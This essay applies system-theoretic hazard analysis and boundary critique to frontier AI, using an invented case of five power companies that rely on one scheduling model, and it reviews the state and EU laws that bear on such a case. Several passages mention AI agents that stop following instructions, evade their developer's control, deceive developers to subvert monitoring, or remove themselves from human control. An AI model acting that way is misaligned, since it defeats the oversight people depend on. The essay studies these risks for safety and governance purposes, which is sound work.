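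A boundary can also be too narrow in time. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. In established industries, engineers begin it at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates instead on the decision to deploy, and so relies on the developer having found no serious problem in a finished model. It contrasts this with aerospace, where test flights matter but confidence in an aircraft rests mostly on careful decisions throughout its design. An analysis that starts too late could include every department of an AI company and still miss the choices that made a hazard likely.

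### Rivals, customers and states as environment

If the boundary is drawn around the developer, everyone else is part of the environment, and under the definition of a hazard the analyst must assume the worst case for that environment. For the developer of the electricity agent, the worst case is customers who keep no backup, a government that hasn't noticed its dependence, and a very cold winter.

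This makes the analysis stricter in a useful way, because the developer can't excuse a fragile design by hoping that its customers will be careful. It has to plan for customers who have no other way to schedule their load, perhaps by keeping an earlier version of the agent ready to take over, or by ensuring the agent can hand the work back to people in stages.

Rivals are harder to fit in. When the chemical plant's designer assumes the worst about the town and the wind, whether the loss happens depends entirely on the release, which she can prevent. With two developers of scheduling agents, the relation is

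(A₁ ∨ A₂) ∧ B ⇒ loss

where Aᵢ is again the failure of an agent that the companies rely on, and B the lack of a backup. Suppose developer 1 assumes the worst about everything outside its boundary. Then B is true and so is A₂, and the loss occurs whatever developer 1 does. Its own hazard no longer makes any difference.

To get a useful answer, the developer has to assume the worst about the missing backup but assume that the rival's agent works. This is sensible, and A₁ still counts as a hazard because A₁ and B together are enough to cause the loss. But the analyst has to add this rule herself. Without it, a developer could excuse itself by arguing that, in the worst case, a rival would cause the blackout anyway, so there is no point in being cautious.

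States raise a similar difficulty. In an extreme case, a government might seize the developer's computers or order it to remove its safeguards, and hardly any design would then remain safe. The analyst therefore has to decide how hostile a state to assume, and she can't make that decision on engineering grounds alone.

To see which hazards remain visible in the electricity example, it helps to split A₁ into two parts. Let S₁ mean that the agent stops following instructions, and D₁ that the companies rely on it. Then

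S₁ ∧ D₁ ∧ B ⇒ loss

The developer has a clear view of S₁. Several of the hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list for a coding agent would apply here with little change, such as an agent having more permissions than its task needs, or working on problems beyond those its developer has validated. Another hazard on their list, a deployment whose dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version, fits the example especially well. They require that such dependencies never arise, and that if they do, the system must detect them and restore the ability to shut down before the AI continues any work that affects safety. The electricity developer could apply this constraint to its own software and to how it installs the agent at each company.

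The developer can also see part of D₁, because its sales records show how many power companies use the agent. Whether it treats this as a hazard depends on its list of losses, because a hazard has to be a state that the designers want to prevent. On the list that Carlucci and colleagues use, revenue is something to protect, and few companies would want to prevent sales to every power company in the country. Concerns about reputation or legal standing might make the developer reconsider, but only if it expected people to blame it for a blackout. If the list included deaths among the public, the same sales records could count as evidence of a hazard.

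The developer assumes B, that the country has no backup, but doesn't list it as a hazard because it is a state of a larger system. So the analysis contains no constraint that would require a backup. Taking B as given could also be expensive, because the developer then has to make the agent extremely reliable. A working backup might prevent the same blackout for less money, but the developer can't compare the two options in an analysis that treats the lack of a backup as fixed.

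### What a developer answers for

The most serious objection to drawing the boundary around the developer is that it divides responsibility as well as work. Leveson's principle is that designers answer for what they can control and for requirements passed down to them. This is fair to the chemical plant's designer, because a zoning authority exists and has its own job to do. It is less satisfactory when nobody has designed the larger system, because then nobody passes requirements down.

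Carlucci and colleagues' model of the laboratory has a row for pausing an AI model, which is how they could tell that no one had been named to do it. It has no row for ordering a national backup for the power supply, so a reader of their analysis of the developer won't notice if no one is responsible for that either.

Someone defending the narrow boundary could reply that it doesn't determine who is to blame. A court might still hold a developer responsible for something its engineers treated as part of the environment, and a government can commission its own analysis of the grid. This is right in principle, but in practice much of the current regulation is about developers. Senate Bill 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks, and providers who adopt the European code commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks. If a developer's analysis is the only one done, its boundary will in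 effect determine which hazards get any attention.

The rule about control also assumes that we can tell how much control a developer has. Rismani and colleagues illustrate system boundaries with a construction company that is repairing a roof. It can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's, so ownership settles the boundary. The electricity developer's control depends partly on its contracts. If it sells the agent only to companies that agree to keep a backup and test it every year, it has some control over backups and, by Leveson's rule, some responsibility for them. Without that condition, backups look like part of the environment. A developer could therefore reduce its responsibility by choosing not to acquire control. A fairer rule would count the control that a developer could reasonably have, though people would disagree about what is reasonable.

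Systems theorists call the examination of such choices "boundary critique". In 1970, C. West Churchman argued that deciding what to include in or exclude from an analysis is vital, and he wanted analysts to consider as much information as possible. In the 1980s, Werner Ulrich developed the idea into a framework for professional practice called critical systems heuristics (CSH). Gerald Midgley later made reflection about boundaries part of his definition of intervening in a system.

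Ulrich writes in *A Brief Introduction to CSH* that boundary judgments determine which observations and values count as relevant. He thinks people can define an improvement only by reference to the whole relevant system, and that otherwise they will improve one part at the expense of the rest. The electricity agent could be an example. Making it more reliable is an improvement from the developer's point of view, but if the power companies respond by giving up their last backups, the country may end up more exposed to a rare failure.

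Ulrich and Reynolds, in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, also separate the people involved in a decision from the people it affects. In the electricity example, the developer and its customers are involved, and the households that would lose heating are affected. To take account of both, Ulrich (2018) suggests in *A Mini-Primer of Boundary Critique* that professionals examine the primary system of concern and a wider "context of application", which covers every effect on third parties, including those whose concerns the primary system doesn't represent. Under boundary critique, the line can still go around the developer, but the developer should state who is outside it and what could happen to them.

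Churchman's advice is hard to follow on its own, because an analyst who keeps sweeping things in ends up with all of society inside the boundary. Ulrich's answer is to make the choice of boundary visible and let other people contest it. In i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022), he concludes that choosing which boundary should guide action is "a question of legitimacy rather than of validity", and he looks to democratic institutions to decide. A private company's hazard analysis seldom goes through such institutions. A regulator could partly make up for this by requiring developers to publish their boundaries and exclusions, and by letting power companies and consumer groups object. This would take time, and companies would probably complain about revealing how they work, but Barrett and colleagues show that a list of exclusions can be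 short and fairly harmless to publish.

The engineers themselves give a reason to take Ulrich's view seriously. Carlucci and colleagues write that different analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which they think should make judgements open to audit, not eliminate them. They present their own results as one defensible application. Rismani and colleagues also accept that an analyst's values affect the outcome. They add that analysts who are free to include social factors are also free to leave them out, so a careless analyst can produce a weaker analysis. If the facts don't settle where the boundary goes, it is reasonable to ask who chooses it.

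As a remedy, they suggest that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, work separately and then compare their lists of hazards. This should catch many oversights. It will help less when all the analysts draw the same boundary, as colleagues at the same developer may well do. An engineer from the grid authority would be more likely to ask what happens to the power supply when every company relies on the same agent.

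## The case for nested analysis from laboratory to nation

The grid authority's engineer can ask what happens when every power company relies on the same agent, but she can't retrain the agent, and she probably can't change the rules under which the companies compete. Any single boundary leaves something important outside it, so supporters of nested analysis draw several, one inside another. The developer keeps its own analysis, and people responsible for the sector and the nation do theirs. Each level passes safety constraints to the level below and receives feedback from it.

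### Systems inside larger systems

Under Leveson's recursive definition, a system at one level is a subsystem of a larger system at the next. The engineers who design a train door treat it as a complete system, while the train's designers treat the door as part of the train, and a railway authority treats the train as part of the railway. People working at higher levels control larger hazards because they can change more things.

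Constraints go the other way, from the whole system down to its parts. Suppose a train's designers worry that a passenger could fall from the train while it is moving. That worry is too general for a door designer to act on, so they turn it into a specific requirement for each part. The doors must stay closed while the train moves, and the drive controls must keep the train from moving while a door is open. Leveson stresses that this translation works only from the top down.

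If C is a constraint on the larger system, and c₁ to cₘ are the constraints its designers hand to the parts, they need

c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₘ ⇒ C

If every part meets its own constraint, the whole meets C. This can fail because nobody takes responsibility for one of the constraints, or because the list of constraints is too short to guarantee C even when all of them are met.

The collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 shows why someone at the higher level has to write the list. Air traffic control and an onboard collision avoidance system were both meant to keep the aircraft apart, and the pilots received conflicting advice. Leveson counts the failure to resolve this conflict among the causes. A rule about which advice pilots should follow has to come from a level above both systems, because it concerns how they work together.

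Leveson's other reason for studying the larger system is that some ways of controlling a hazard require smaller sacrifices than others. Engineers might be able to control a hazard in a spacecraft launch by changing the spacecraft, the launch site, the procedures, the launch control system or some mixture of these. A team allowed to change only the spacecraft could have to give up a good deal of performance to prevent something that a new procedure would have prevented easily. The electricity developer limited its options in the same way when it treated the lack of a backup as fixed. She gives similar advice about adding a new component to an existing system, which is more or less what a power company does when it deploys an AI agent.

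A hazard can belong to more than one level. A chemical plant's designers and a government agency may both be concerned with toxic releases, but the agency may only approve and inspect the design, not create it.

Leveson notes that many social systems evolved without a designer, but she argues that anyone who tries to improve one is redesigning it and can follow the same steps for passing constraints down. She includes public health, food safety and financial risk, and *Pharmacovigilance strategy* recounts how analysts have since applied STAMP to drug safety. Her argument is a good reply to the claim that only machines have designs, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone is able to carry out the redesign. A plant's owner can do so, but there may be nobody who can for a country's power sector.

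### Rasmussen's levels and the drift towards danger

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a similar framework in 1997. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes how he had looked at the way people manage risk in various sectors of society and saw that each level had its own specialists. Human factors researchers studied the individual worker, management scientists studied the organisation, and lawyers and political scientists studied society. He concluded that combining their models could not produce a general account of accidents, so his single framework covers every level, from government through regulators, companies, managers and staff to the work itself. Laws and instructions go down through these levels, and reports of what is actually happening go up.

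Rasmussen also described how safety erodes without anyone deciding that it should. Workers try to save effort and organisations try to save money. Most of the shortcuts they take are sensible and do no harm at the time, so people keep taking them, and their behaviour drifts towards the boundary of safe performance. People at one level usually can't see how much of the safety margin people elsewhere have already used.

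Drift is one of the better arguments for nested analysis. If a budget cut at head office leads staff to take shortcuts, an analyst who studies only the work floor will see carelessness and recommend training. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar pattern for AI developers, in which several internal policies loosen together under pressure for productivity. An analyst studying the whole sector could at least ask where that pressure comes from and whether anyone at that level could reduce it.

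Leveson's general control structure puts legislatures at the top, followed by regulators, industry associations and courts, then company managers, then the people who run projects or operations, and finally the physical process. She draws two such hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it, with information passing between them. For AI, these would correspond roughly to the developer and the deployer, who may answer to different regulators.

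The top level can be international. *A discussion on the implementation of the Polar Code* uses STAMP to study the training of ships' crews for icy waters, and puts the International Maritime Organization above the states where ships are registered. An analyst can't assume that every field has such a body.

### What each level has to specify

Besides drawing the levels as stacked boxes, the analyst has to state five things for each level. A management reform at NASA illustrates them for a system that is an organisation. After the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia, the accident investigators recommended an Independent Technical Authority, and Leveson describes the requirements that analysts drew up for it.

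1. **Hazard.** This has to be a state of the system at that level. For NASA's management it was poor engineering and management decision making leading to a loss, which is a state of an organisation and not of a spacecraft.
2. **Controller.** Somebody must be responsible for preventing the hazard. "NASA" would be too vague an answer, because the people under pressure to launch also work there.
3. **Authority.** The controller must be able to give orders to the people whose behaviour matters. At NASA, technical decisions about safety had to be independent of cost and schedule, which would be difficult if a project manager could overrule them.
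4. **Feedback.** The controller must find out what is happening in time to act. The NASA requirements called for correct, complete and up-to-date information.
5. **Constraint handed down.** The level below needs something specific enough to act on. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four named hazards, one of which is that a weapon involved in an accident produces a nuclear yield.

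*A Systems‐Based Approach for Analyzing Interorganizational Coordination Within Port Risk Control Structures* uses a longer list of nine functions, including the sensors that supply feedback and the disturbances that upset a process. A shorter list is easier to apply to a ministry.

A controller can have all five entries filled in and still be unable to control anything. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives four conditions, taken from Leveson, that help identify such cases. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves.

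Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk classification system. The authorities had plenty of power, but they acted on illegitimate data, did not understand what a false accusation would do to a family, and lacked safeguards for when they were wrong. Some families lost their homes. Giving a controller more authority without better feedback can therefore make things worse, which is relevant to proposals for emergency powers over AI.

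A single AI safety constraint can need several owners. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes a frontier AI constraint that safeguards must match a deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. If prevention fails, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. A developer can test for capabilities before release, but a deployer may be the first to see what the model does in practice. If neither wants to restrict a profitable product, someone above them may have to. In a nested analysis, each of these jobs needs its own owner, and the deployer needs a way to tell the others what it sees.

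### How far up the existing work on AI goes

Several researchers have applied parts of this approach to AI. Their work differs in how far it extends from the laboratory toward the nation, and in whether it covers catastrophes or more ordinary harms.

Dobbe argues that developers typically don't control all the conditions behind an accident, so analysts must also study institutions to find all the hazards and assign responsibility for them properly. One of his examples is a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on "Autopilot" failed to brake for a truck and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla emphasised that drivers must stay engaged, but US accident investigators also found that the car's design let drivers rely too much on the automation and stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe infers that Tesla needed better constraints on how people could use the feature, and that it should either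 make the vision system detect such trucks or restrict the system to settings where its mistakes aren't dangerous.

His account extends up to government agencies and the courts that review them. The harms are serious but familiar, such as a fatal crash, discriminatory policing and false accusations of fraud. He illustrates his lessons with examples rather than analysing one system from top to bottom.

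In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write about existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They adapt Leveson's control structure and sort risks into three scopes. AI system risks concern whether an individual system can operate safely. Operational risks concern whether an organisation can run it safely, and institutional and societal risks concern whether global society and its main institutions can act prudently. Competition spans the last two scopes, since pressure on a company to neglect safety is an operational risk and an AI arms race is a societal one. This fits nesting well, because the company would have to resist the pressure and someone else would have to reduce it.

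Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper covers the levels from laboratory to nation, but it is a guide for researchers choosing what to work on and doesn't assign constraints to particular controllers. It also defines a hazard more loosely than Leveson does, as a source of danger with the potential to harm. On that definition a mountain could be a hazard, though there would be little point in assigning it a constraint. The paper emphasises diffuse influences, such as safety culture and the quality of an organisation's leadership, and argues that researchers shouldn't have to link their work directly to a particular failure. This is reasonable advice about research, but a nested analysis would still need to specify who is responsible for maintaining the safety culture.

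They do explain why catastrophe puts more strain on a control structure. They describe risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope, and point out that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a very powerful system. In aviation, regulators learn a great deal from accident reports. If there may be no chance to learn from a first accident, the people at the upper levels need feedback from tests and near misses before any loss occurs, and somebody must have a duty to send it to them.

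The most detailed attempts to analyse a future AI system inside a whole sector come from Paul Salmon, Scott McLean and their colleagues, many of them at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Australia. They work in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems perform together. On their UniSC project page, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, they call for controls on the people who design and develop AGI, inside the AGI itself, and in the wider systems where it will operate, for example through regulation and monitoring. These three kinds of control are close to the levels of a nested analysis. In an earlier literature review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021), the group criticised AGI safety research for containing little formal modelling of risks.

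In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined a government-owned AGI called MILTON that manages the roads of one Australian state around 2050. They held workshops to work out what MILTON would do, using a STAMP model of today's Australian roads as one input. Then they drew networks of the tasks, the actors and the information passing between them. The 33 actors included police, cyclists, social media, the state government and the federal road regulator.

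To find risks, an analyst broke the links one at a time and asked what would happen if the information didn't arrive. For instance, if MILTON doesn't receive data about crashes, it can't learn what is causing them. The analyst found 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between actors. Most concerned safety or traffic efficiency. The researchers coded 21 of the 363 as risks that MILTON would remove itself from human control.

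The study is mostly about ordinary harm on the roads, with loss of control as a small part. It extends up to the federal regulator, but shows the regulator as one point in a network, next to the cyclists, rather than as a controller with authority over the state. The researchers say the network covers only links to and from MILTON, though this may not be exact, because they count 546 links among the 33 actors and only 64 could start or end at MILTON. If their description is right, nobody could use the network to check whether the federal regulator can order the state to switch MILTON off.

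A more general limitation of the method is that it only considers risks that start with information failing to arrive. STPA also covers cases where a regulator receives a good warning but does nothing or acts too late. Those cases could matter more than failures of information to arrive in society-wide scenarios, where many people may know about a danger but be unwilling to pay to prevent it.

In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) also analysed an imagined combat drone system run by an AGI, again by removing parts and links. They found five main categories of risk: poor performance, goals that don't match people's, superintelligence, too much control by the AGI, and enfeeblement (people losing abilities they no longer use). In a related conference paper, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon and McLean judged that the most critical risks arise when the AGI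 pursues its goals at the expense of other values or becomes too intelligent for people to manage. They were less worried about poor performance. The drone system is much closer to catastrophe than road traffic is, but it is still a single weapon and the people around it, not a nation.

At the other extreme, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that uses no machine learning. The tool, Avola, applies written welfare law and helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for benefits. The city lists it in a public register of the algorithms it uses. The researchers, who include Dobbe, asked eight people from the city's staff, municipal ombudsmen and civil society organisations to help map how Avola works and who oversees it, then used the maps for an STPA.

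The participants helped them identify hazards that, they report, nobody could have seen from the register alone, including people being denied benefits, worsening system performance, and people being unable to contest wrong decisions. The mapping also involved differences in power that are easy to overlook. In Leveson's terms, a municipal ombudsman is a plausible controller but a civil society organisation is not. The ombudsman has a mandate from the city council, and the city must cooperate with an investigation, whereas the organisation has no such authority and works by persuading people who do.

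De Troya and colleagues focus on one city government and treat national law mainly as the rules that Avola applies. They study ordinary administrative harm with only eight participants, but they could question real officials, which nobody can do for MILTON. They left out Avola's developers because they were mainly interested in the register, so their boundary is almost the opposite of one drawn around the developer.

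The widest analysis is *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, a self-published chapter on the global political economy of frontier AI. It identifies 14 controllers, 26 control actions, 65 unsafe control actions and nine loss scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues found far more scenarios inside a single company. The two counts depend heavily on how finely each analyst divides things up, so we can infer little from them about which system is more dangerous. But a very wide analysis can stay short if the analyst is willing to leave out detail, so including society doesn't always make an STPA unmanageable, though a list of nine scenarios for the whole world must omit a lot.

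The best evidence about who does what comes from work on ordinary harms in existing institutions. Work on catastrophe either relies on imagined scenarios or is too general to show who should do what. Nested analysis of a society-wide loss of control is still mostly a proposal, though parts of it are promising.

### Does nesting only rename the problem?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that it changes nothing. Nobody controls the whole of a society-wide scenario, and adding a national level to a diagram doesn't give anyone new powers. If no one can restrain the rival developers, an empty box at the top of the diagram only restates the problem.

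A nested analysis records who has the authority to enforce each constraint, and leaves the entry blank if nobody does. The sceptic is right that an analyst can't create authority by drawing it, but a blank entry shows where it is missing. "The country has lost control of its power supply" and "no official can order power companies to keep a backup scheduler" may both be true of the same country, but only the second gives a legislature something specific to change. Some legislatures have already made this kind of change by passing laws that give regulators authority over AI developers.

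The entries also make it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is dealing with a hazard. If the developer's engineers leave the backup to the government, and the government's analysts list no constraint about backups, a person comparing the two documents can see the gap, even though each could look complete on its own.

A named owner may still be unable to do the job. A law might make one official responsible for national AI safety without giving her a budget, access to the companies or the power to stop anything. Dobbe reports a similar concern about human oversight of AI, which critics fear can become a rubber stamp and leave front-line operators taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Naming an owner who can't act may be worse than leaving the entry blank, because people stop looking for someone who can. The entries for authority and feedback therefore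 matter as much as the name, and an analyst should count an owner who lacks either as a gap.

The entries for the upper levels may also be the weakest. *Examining Coroners’ Recommendations for Health and Safety Management*, a STAMP study of older truck drivers in road freight, notes that earlier research identified few contributing factors at the upper levels of the systems it examined. As a result, researchers have done little on how to change the behaviour of the most influential controllers. Drivers and vehicles are easier to investigate than ministries. The same could easily happen with AI, where researchers may prefer the technical work at the lower levels to the work at the upper levels, which is largely reading statutes.

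Speed is another difficulty. *Engineering a Safer World*, an online essay on AI loss of control that shares its title with a book by Leveson, cites her warning about time lags in control loops. Standards can take years to develop, while a developer can change a model in weeks. The essay also quotes her view that government must step in when companies can't or won't meet their responsibilities for public safety, but that it is much better for company management to take responsibility itself. So even on Leveson's account, the upper levels can't replace careful work inside the laboratory. They would do better to set constraints that stay valid when the model changes, such as a duty to be able to withdraw it safely, than to try to keep up with each version.

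McLean has questioned whether future AI systems will fit into a hierarchy of levels. If they don't, methods such as STAMP might not be relevant to them, and analysts might need networks instead. That would explain the choice of method for MILTON. But a network of equal points makes it harder to see who can give orders to whom, which people still need to know when they want to switch something off.

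## The electricity scenario analysed at three levels

The electricity scheduler example is small enough to work through in full, with a hazard, a controller, control actions, feedback and a constraint at each level. The country, its companies and all their figures are invented to illustrate the method, and they are not evidence of how likely such a failure is.

Suppose five companies supply the country, and each uses the same AI model to schedule 6 gigawatts (GW) of load. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. When a company withdraws the model, trained staff have to schedule its load by hand. The five companies share one pool of these staff, who can handle 12 GW in total. In the earlier version of the scenario, nobody had another method ready, so this country is a little better prepared.

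| Level | Hazard | Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Constraint passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | An installed agent stops following instructions, or a customer can't remove it safely | The developer's managers and safety staff | Test, update, restrict or suspend the agent; choose customers and contract terms | Test results, activity logs, customers' complaints, sales records | To engineers and installers: staff must be able to take over from the agent in stages |
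| Sector | One model schedules more than 12 GW | The grid authority | Limit the load on each model; order drills; decide who withdraws first | Returns in which each company names its model and load; drill results; size of the staff pool | To the companies: no model may schedule more than 12 GW in total |
| Nation | An essential service depends on a model that no official can order out of use without cutting off the service | The government | Pass laws; give regulators powers and money; order withdrawal | Reports from the grid authority and from AI regulators; joint exercises | To the grid authority: the country must be able to lose any one model without a blackout |

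The developer's analysis resembles existing analyses of coding agents. The developer's managers can test the agent, narrow its permissions or suspend it, and the constraint they give their engineers applies to each installation separately. They can check that constraint with a trial at one customer. If staff there can take over from the agent smoothly, staff at the other four probably can too, provided the companies do so one at a time.

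The grid authority balances the country's electricity supply and demand and can give orders to the power companies. The hazard at its level involves all five companies together, so a trial at one of them won't reveal it. The hazard at the government's level is more general, because the government must consider water and hospitals as well as electricity. The government's main control action is to delegate authority, and it depends on whoever receives that authority for most of its feedback.

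The grid authority can give orders to the five companies but not to the developer that supplies them, although the table makes the levels look like a single hierarchy. A constraint on the developer has to come from the government by another route, perhaps through an AI regulator. The government therefore passes constraints down two branches, as in Leveson's general control structure, and officials in one branch may never speak to officials in the other.

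### A hazard that exists only at sector level

Let L be the total load that one model schedules, and M the load that staff can take over by hand. The sector's hazard is

L > M

With the figures above, the requirement for staff looks like this:

- one company withdraws the model: 6 GW, which is within the 12 GW that staff can handle;
- all five withdraw it: 5 × 6 = 30 GW, which leaves 30 − 12 = 18 GW with nobody to schedule it.

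Suppose each company runs a careful drill in which it switches off the model, calls in the shared staff and finds that they could have handled another 6 GW. All five companies can truthfully report that they passed. But adding up their reports would count the same staff five times and give 60 GW of cover for 30 GW of load.

The hazard begins when a third company adopts the model. Two companies need 12 GW of cover, which is exactly what the staff can provide, but three need 18 GW, leaving a shortfall of 6 GW. The third company's engineers could repeat the first company's analysis and reach the same reassuring answer, because nothing about their own company is different. Once all five companies rely on the model, none can remove the hazard alone. If one leaves, 24 GW still depends on the model, and three would have to leave to bring the total down to 12 GW.

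The five companies may not all have to withdraw at once. If a company needs a week to install a different scheduler, staff could cover two companies in the first week, two more in the second and the last one in the third. That avoids a blackout, but the faulty model would keep scheduling 18 GW in the first week and 6 GW in the second. The country might accept this if the model has only become a bit unreliable, but two weeks is a long time if attackers control it. Somebody also has to decide which companies go first, since otherwise all five may call on the same staff on the same morning.

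The grid authority then has to translate its cap into duties for each company. The limit of 12 GW on one model applies to the five companies' combined total, so no company can comply with it alone. One option is to give each company an equal share of 2.4 GW on any one model, which keeps the total within 5 × 2.4 = 12 GW. Each company can check its own compliance, but it would need at least three models to schedule its 6 GW.

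The other translation is a permit, which a company has to get before it moves load to a model. The authority refuses any request that would take the total above 12 GW. Companies would probably prefer this because each could stay with one model, but it works only if the authority knows the running total.

That total could be hard to find. Suppose two companies buy the agent from its developer, two buy a scheduling product from a software firm, and the fifth buys a product from another software firm. Counted by product, the totals are 12, 12 and 6 GW, all within the cap. But if both software firms built their products on the developer's model, the model's total is 30 GW. The developer's sales records list only two power companies and two software firms, and the developer may not know who the software firms' customers are. The authority would have to find out which model each product runs on,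 and the power companies may not know this.

Even a well-enforced cap protects the country only from the failure of one model. If two models failed in the same week, staff might have to take over 24 GW and would be able to schedule only half of it. The authority could lower the cap to allow for this, but the companies would then have to run more models or employ more staff.

### Powers over developers in three American states

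At the national level, someone has to be able to impose the cap, someone has to find out when companies break it, and someone has to be able to order the model out of use. The government in the example is imaginary, but existing laws can be tested against the example. The closest US laws come from three states.

The California Legislature passed Senate Bill 53 in 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026. From 2027, developers must file a disclosure statement to operate there, and from 2028 they must publish a safety framework and pay for audits.

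All three laws apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that today, though Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If the electricity companies used a specialised model trained with less computing power, none of the three laws would apply to its developer.

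The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
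2. act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition fits part of the electricity example. A winter blackout could kill more than 50 people, and an agent that no longer follows instructions is arguably evading its user's control. Suppose instead that the agent has an ordinary fault that corrupts its schedules. All five companies withdraw it on the same day, the staff can't cope, and the blackout kills just as many people. The model has probably done none of the three things the definition lists. The dependence of 30 GW on one model contributed to the deaths in both versions, but the definition doesn't include it.

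Officials would probably not hear about the danger in time either. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incidents", three of which require actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

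When the example ends, the agent no longer follows instructions, but the power is still on and nobody is hurt. The developer would not have to report anything unless the agent had also deceived it. California allows 15 days for a report, and the other two states allow 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this doesn't help because the event must first qualify as a critical safety incident. In Leveson's terms, three of the four kinds of report are triggered by a loss, but the grid authority needs to hear about the hazard.

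Large developers also have to send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. These cover the developers' internal use of their models, not power companies' use of them. Developers must publish a summary of their wider assessments when they release a model, before customers have had time to depend on it.

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* offers the best prospect of better feedback. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may consider additional reporting requirements to help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly ask developers which essential services rely on their models. It may also pass incident reports to other government bodies, and it can consider the need to coordinate with them. California and Illinois also allow officials to pass incident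 reports to other state agencies. None of the three states requires officials to do so, so one office could hold a report that the electricity regulator knows nothing about.

None of the three laws lets an official cap the use of a model or order a developer to withdraw one. New York and Illinois do forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and the penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day. But the statement consists mainly of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the laws give officials no way to refuse it on the ground that a model is dangerous.

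Developers largely decide what their safety frameworks require. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the Californian bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

They must then comply with their own frameworks, so a cap could be enforced indirectly. If the developer promised in its framework never to let more than 12 GW depend on its model, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty if it broke that promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California and, for repeated violations, $3 million in the other two states. A developer counts as large once its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. The developer could also drop the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification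 within 30 days.

The Illinois law adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as going significantly beyond the other two states' laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must examine the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named and empowered senior staff to carry them out. That could answer one of the questions Carlucci and colleagues raised about leading laboratories, where the public record didn't show who could pull back a model already in use. However, the auditors check the developer's compliance with its own duties, so they wouldn't add up the load across five power companies.

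New York's law also does not prevent a large developer from arguing after a blackout that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. The developer could blame the companies for keeping too few staff, and the companies could blame the developer for selling them a faulty agent. Both would have a point, and a court might be able to divide the blame between them, but that would come too late for the people without heating. The dispute would be easier to settle if someone had been responsible for the cap beforehand.

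### European duties and a provider's reach

The EU's rules are broader. Under the AI Act, providers (roughly what American laws call developers) of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". A risk is systemic if it is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale along the value chain, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers who sign the Code of Practice commit to a particular way of assessing these risks, and the assessment has to cover loss of control.

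It is debatable whether the electricity hazard counts as a systemic risk. A provider could object that the danger isn't specific to its model's capabilities, since any scheduling program would cause the same trouble if all five companies relied on it. One could reply that the companies would never have handed their scheduling to a less capable program, so their dependence does come from what the model can do. The reply seems stronger, particularly because the definition mentions reach. If it holds, the provider has to consider the whole country's dependence, which is much more than an American state requires of it.

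Officials can also do more about it. The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out the Commission's power to request three kinds of measure from a provider:

- steps to comply with its basic obligations;
- mitigation, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at the level of the whole EU;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

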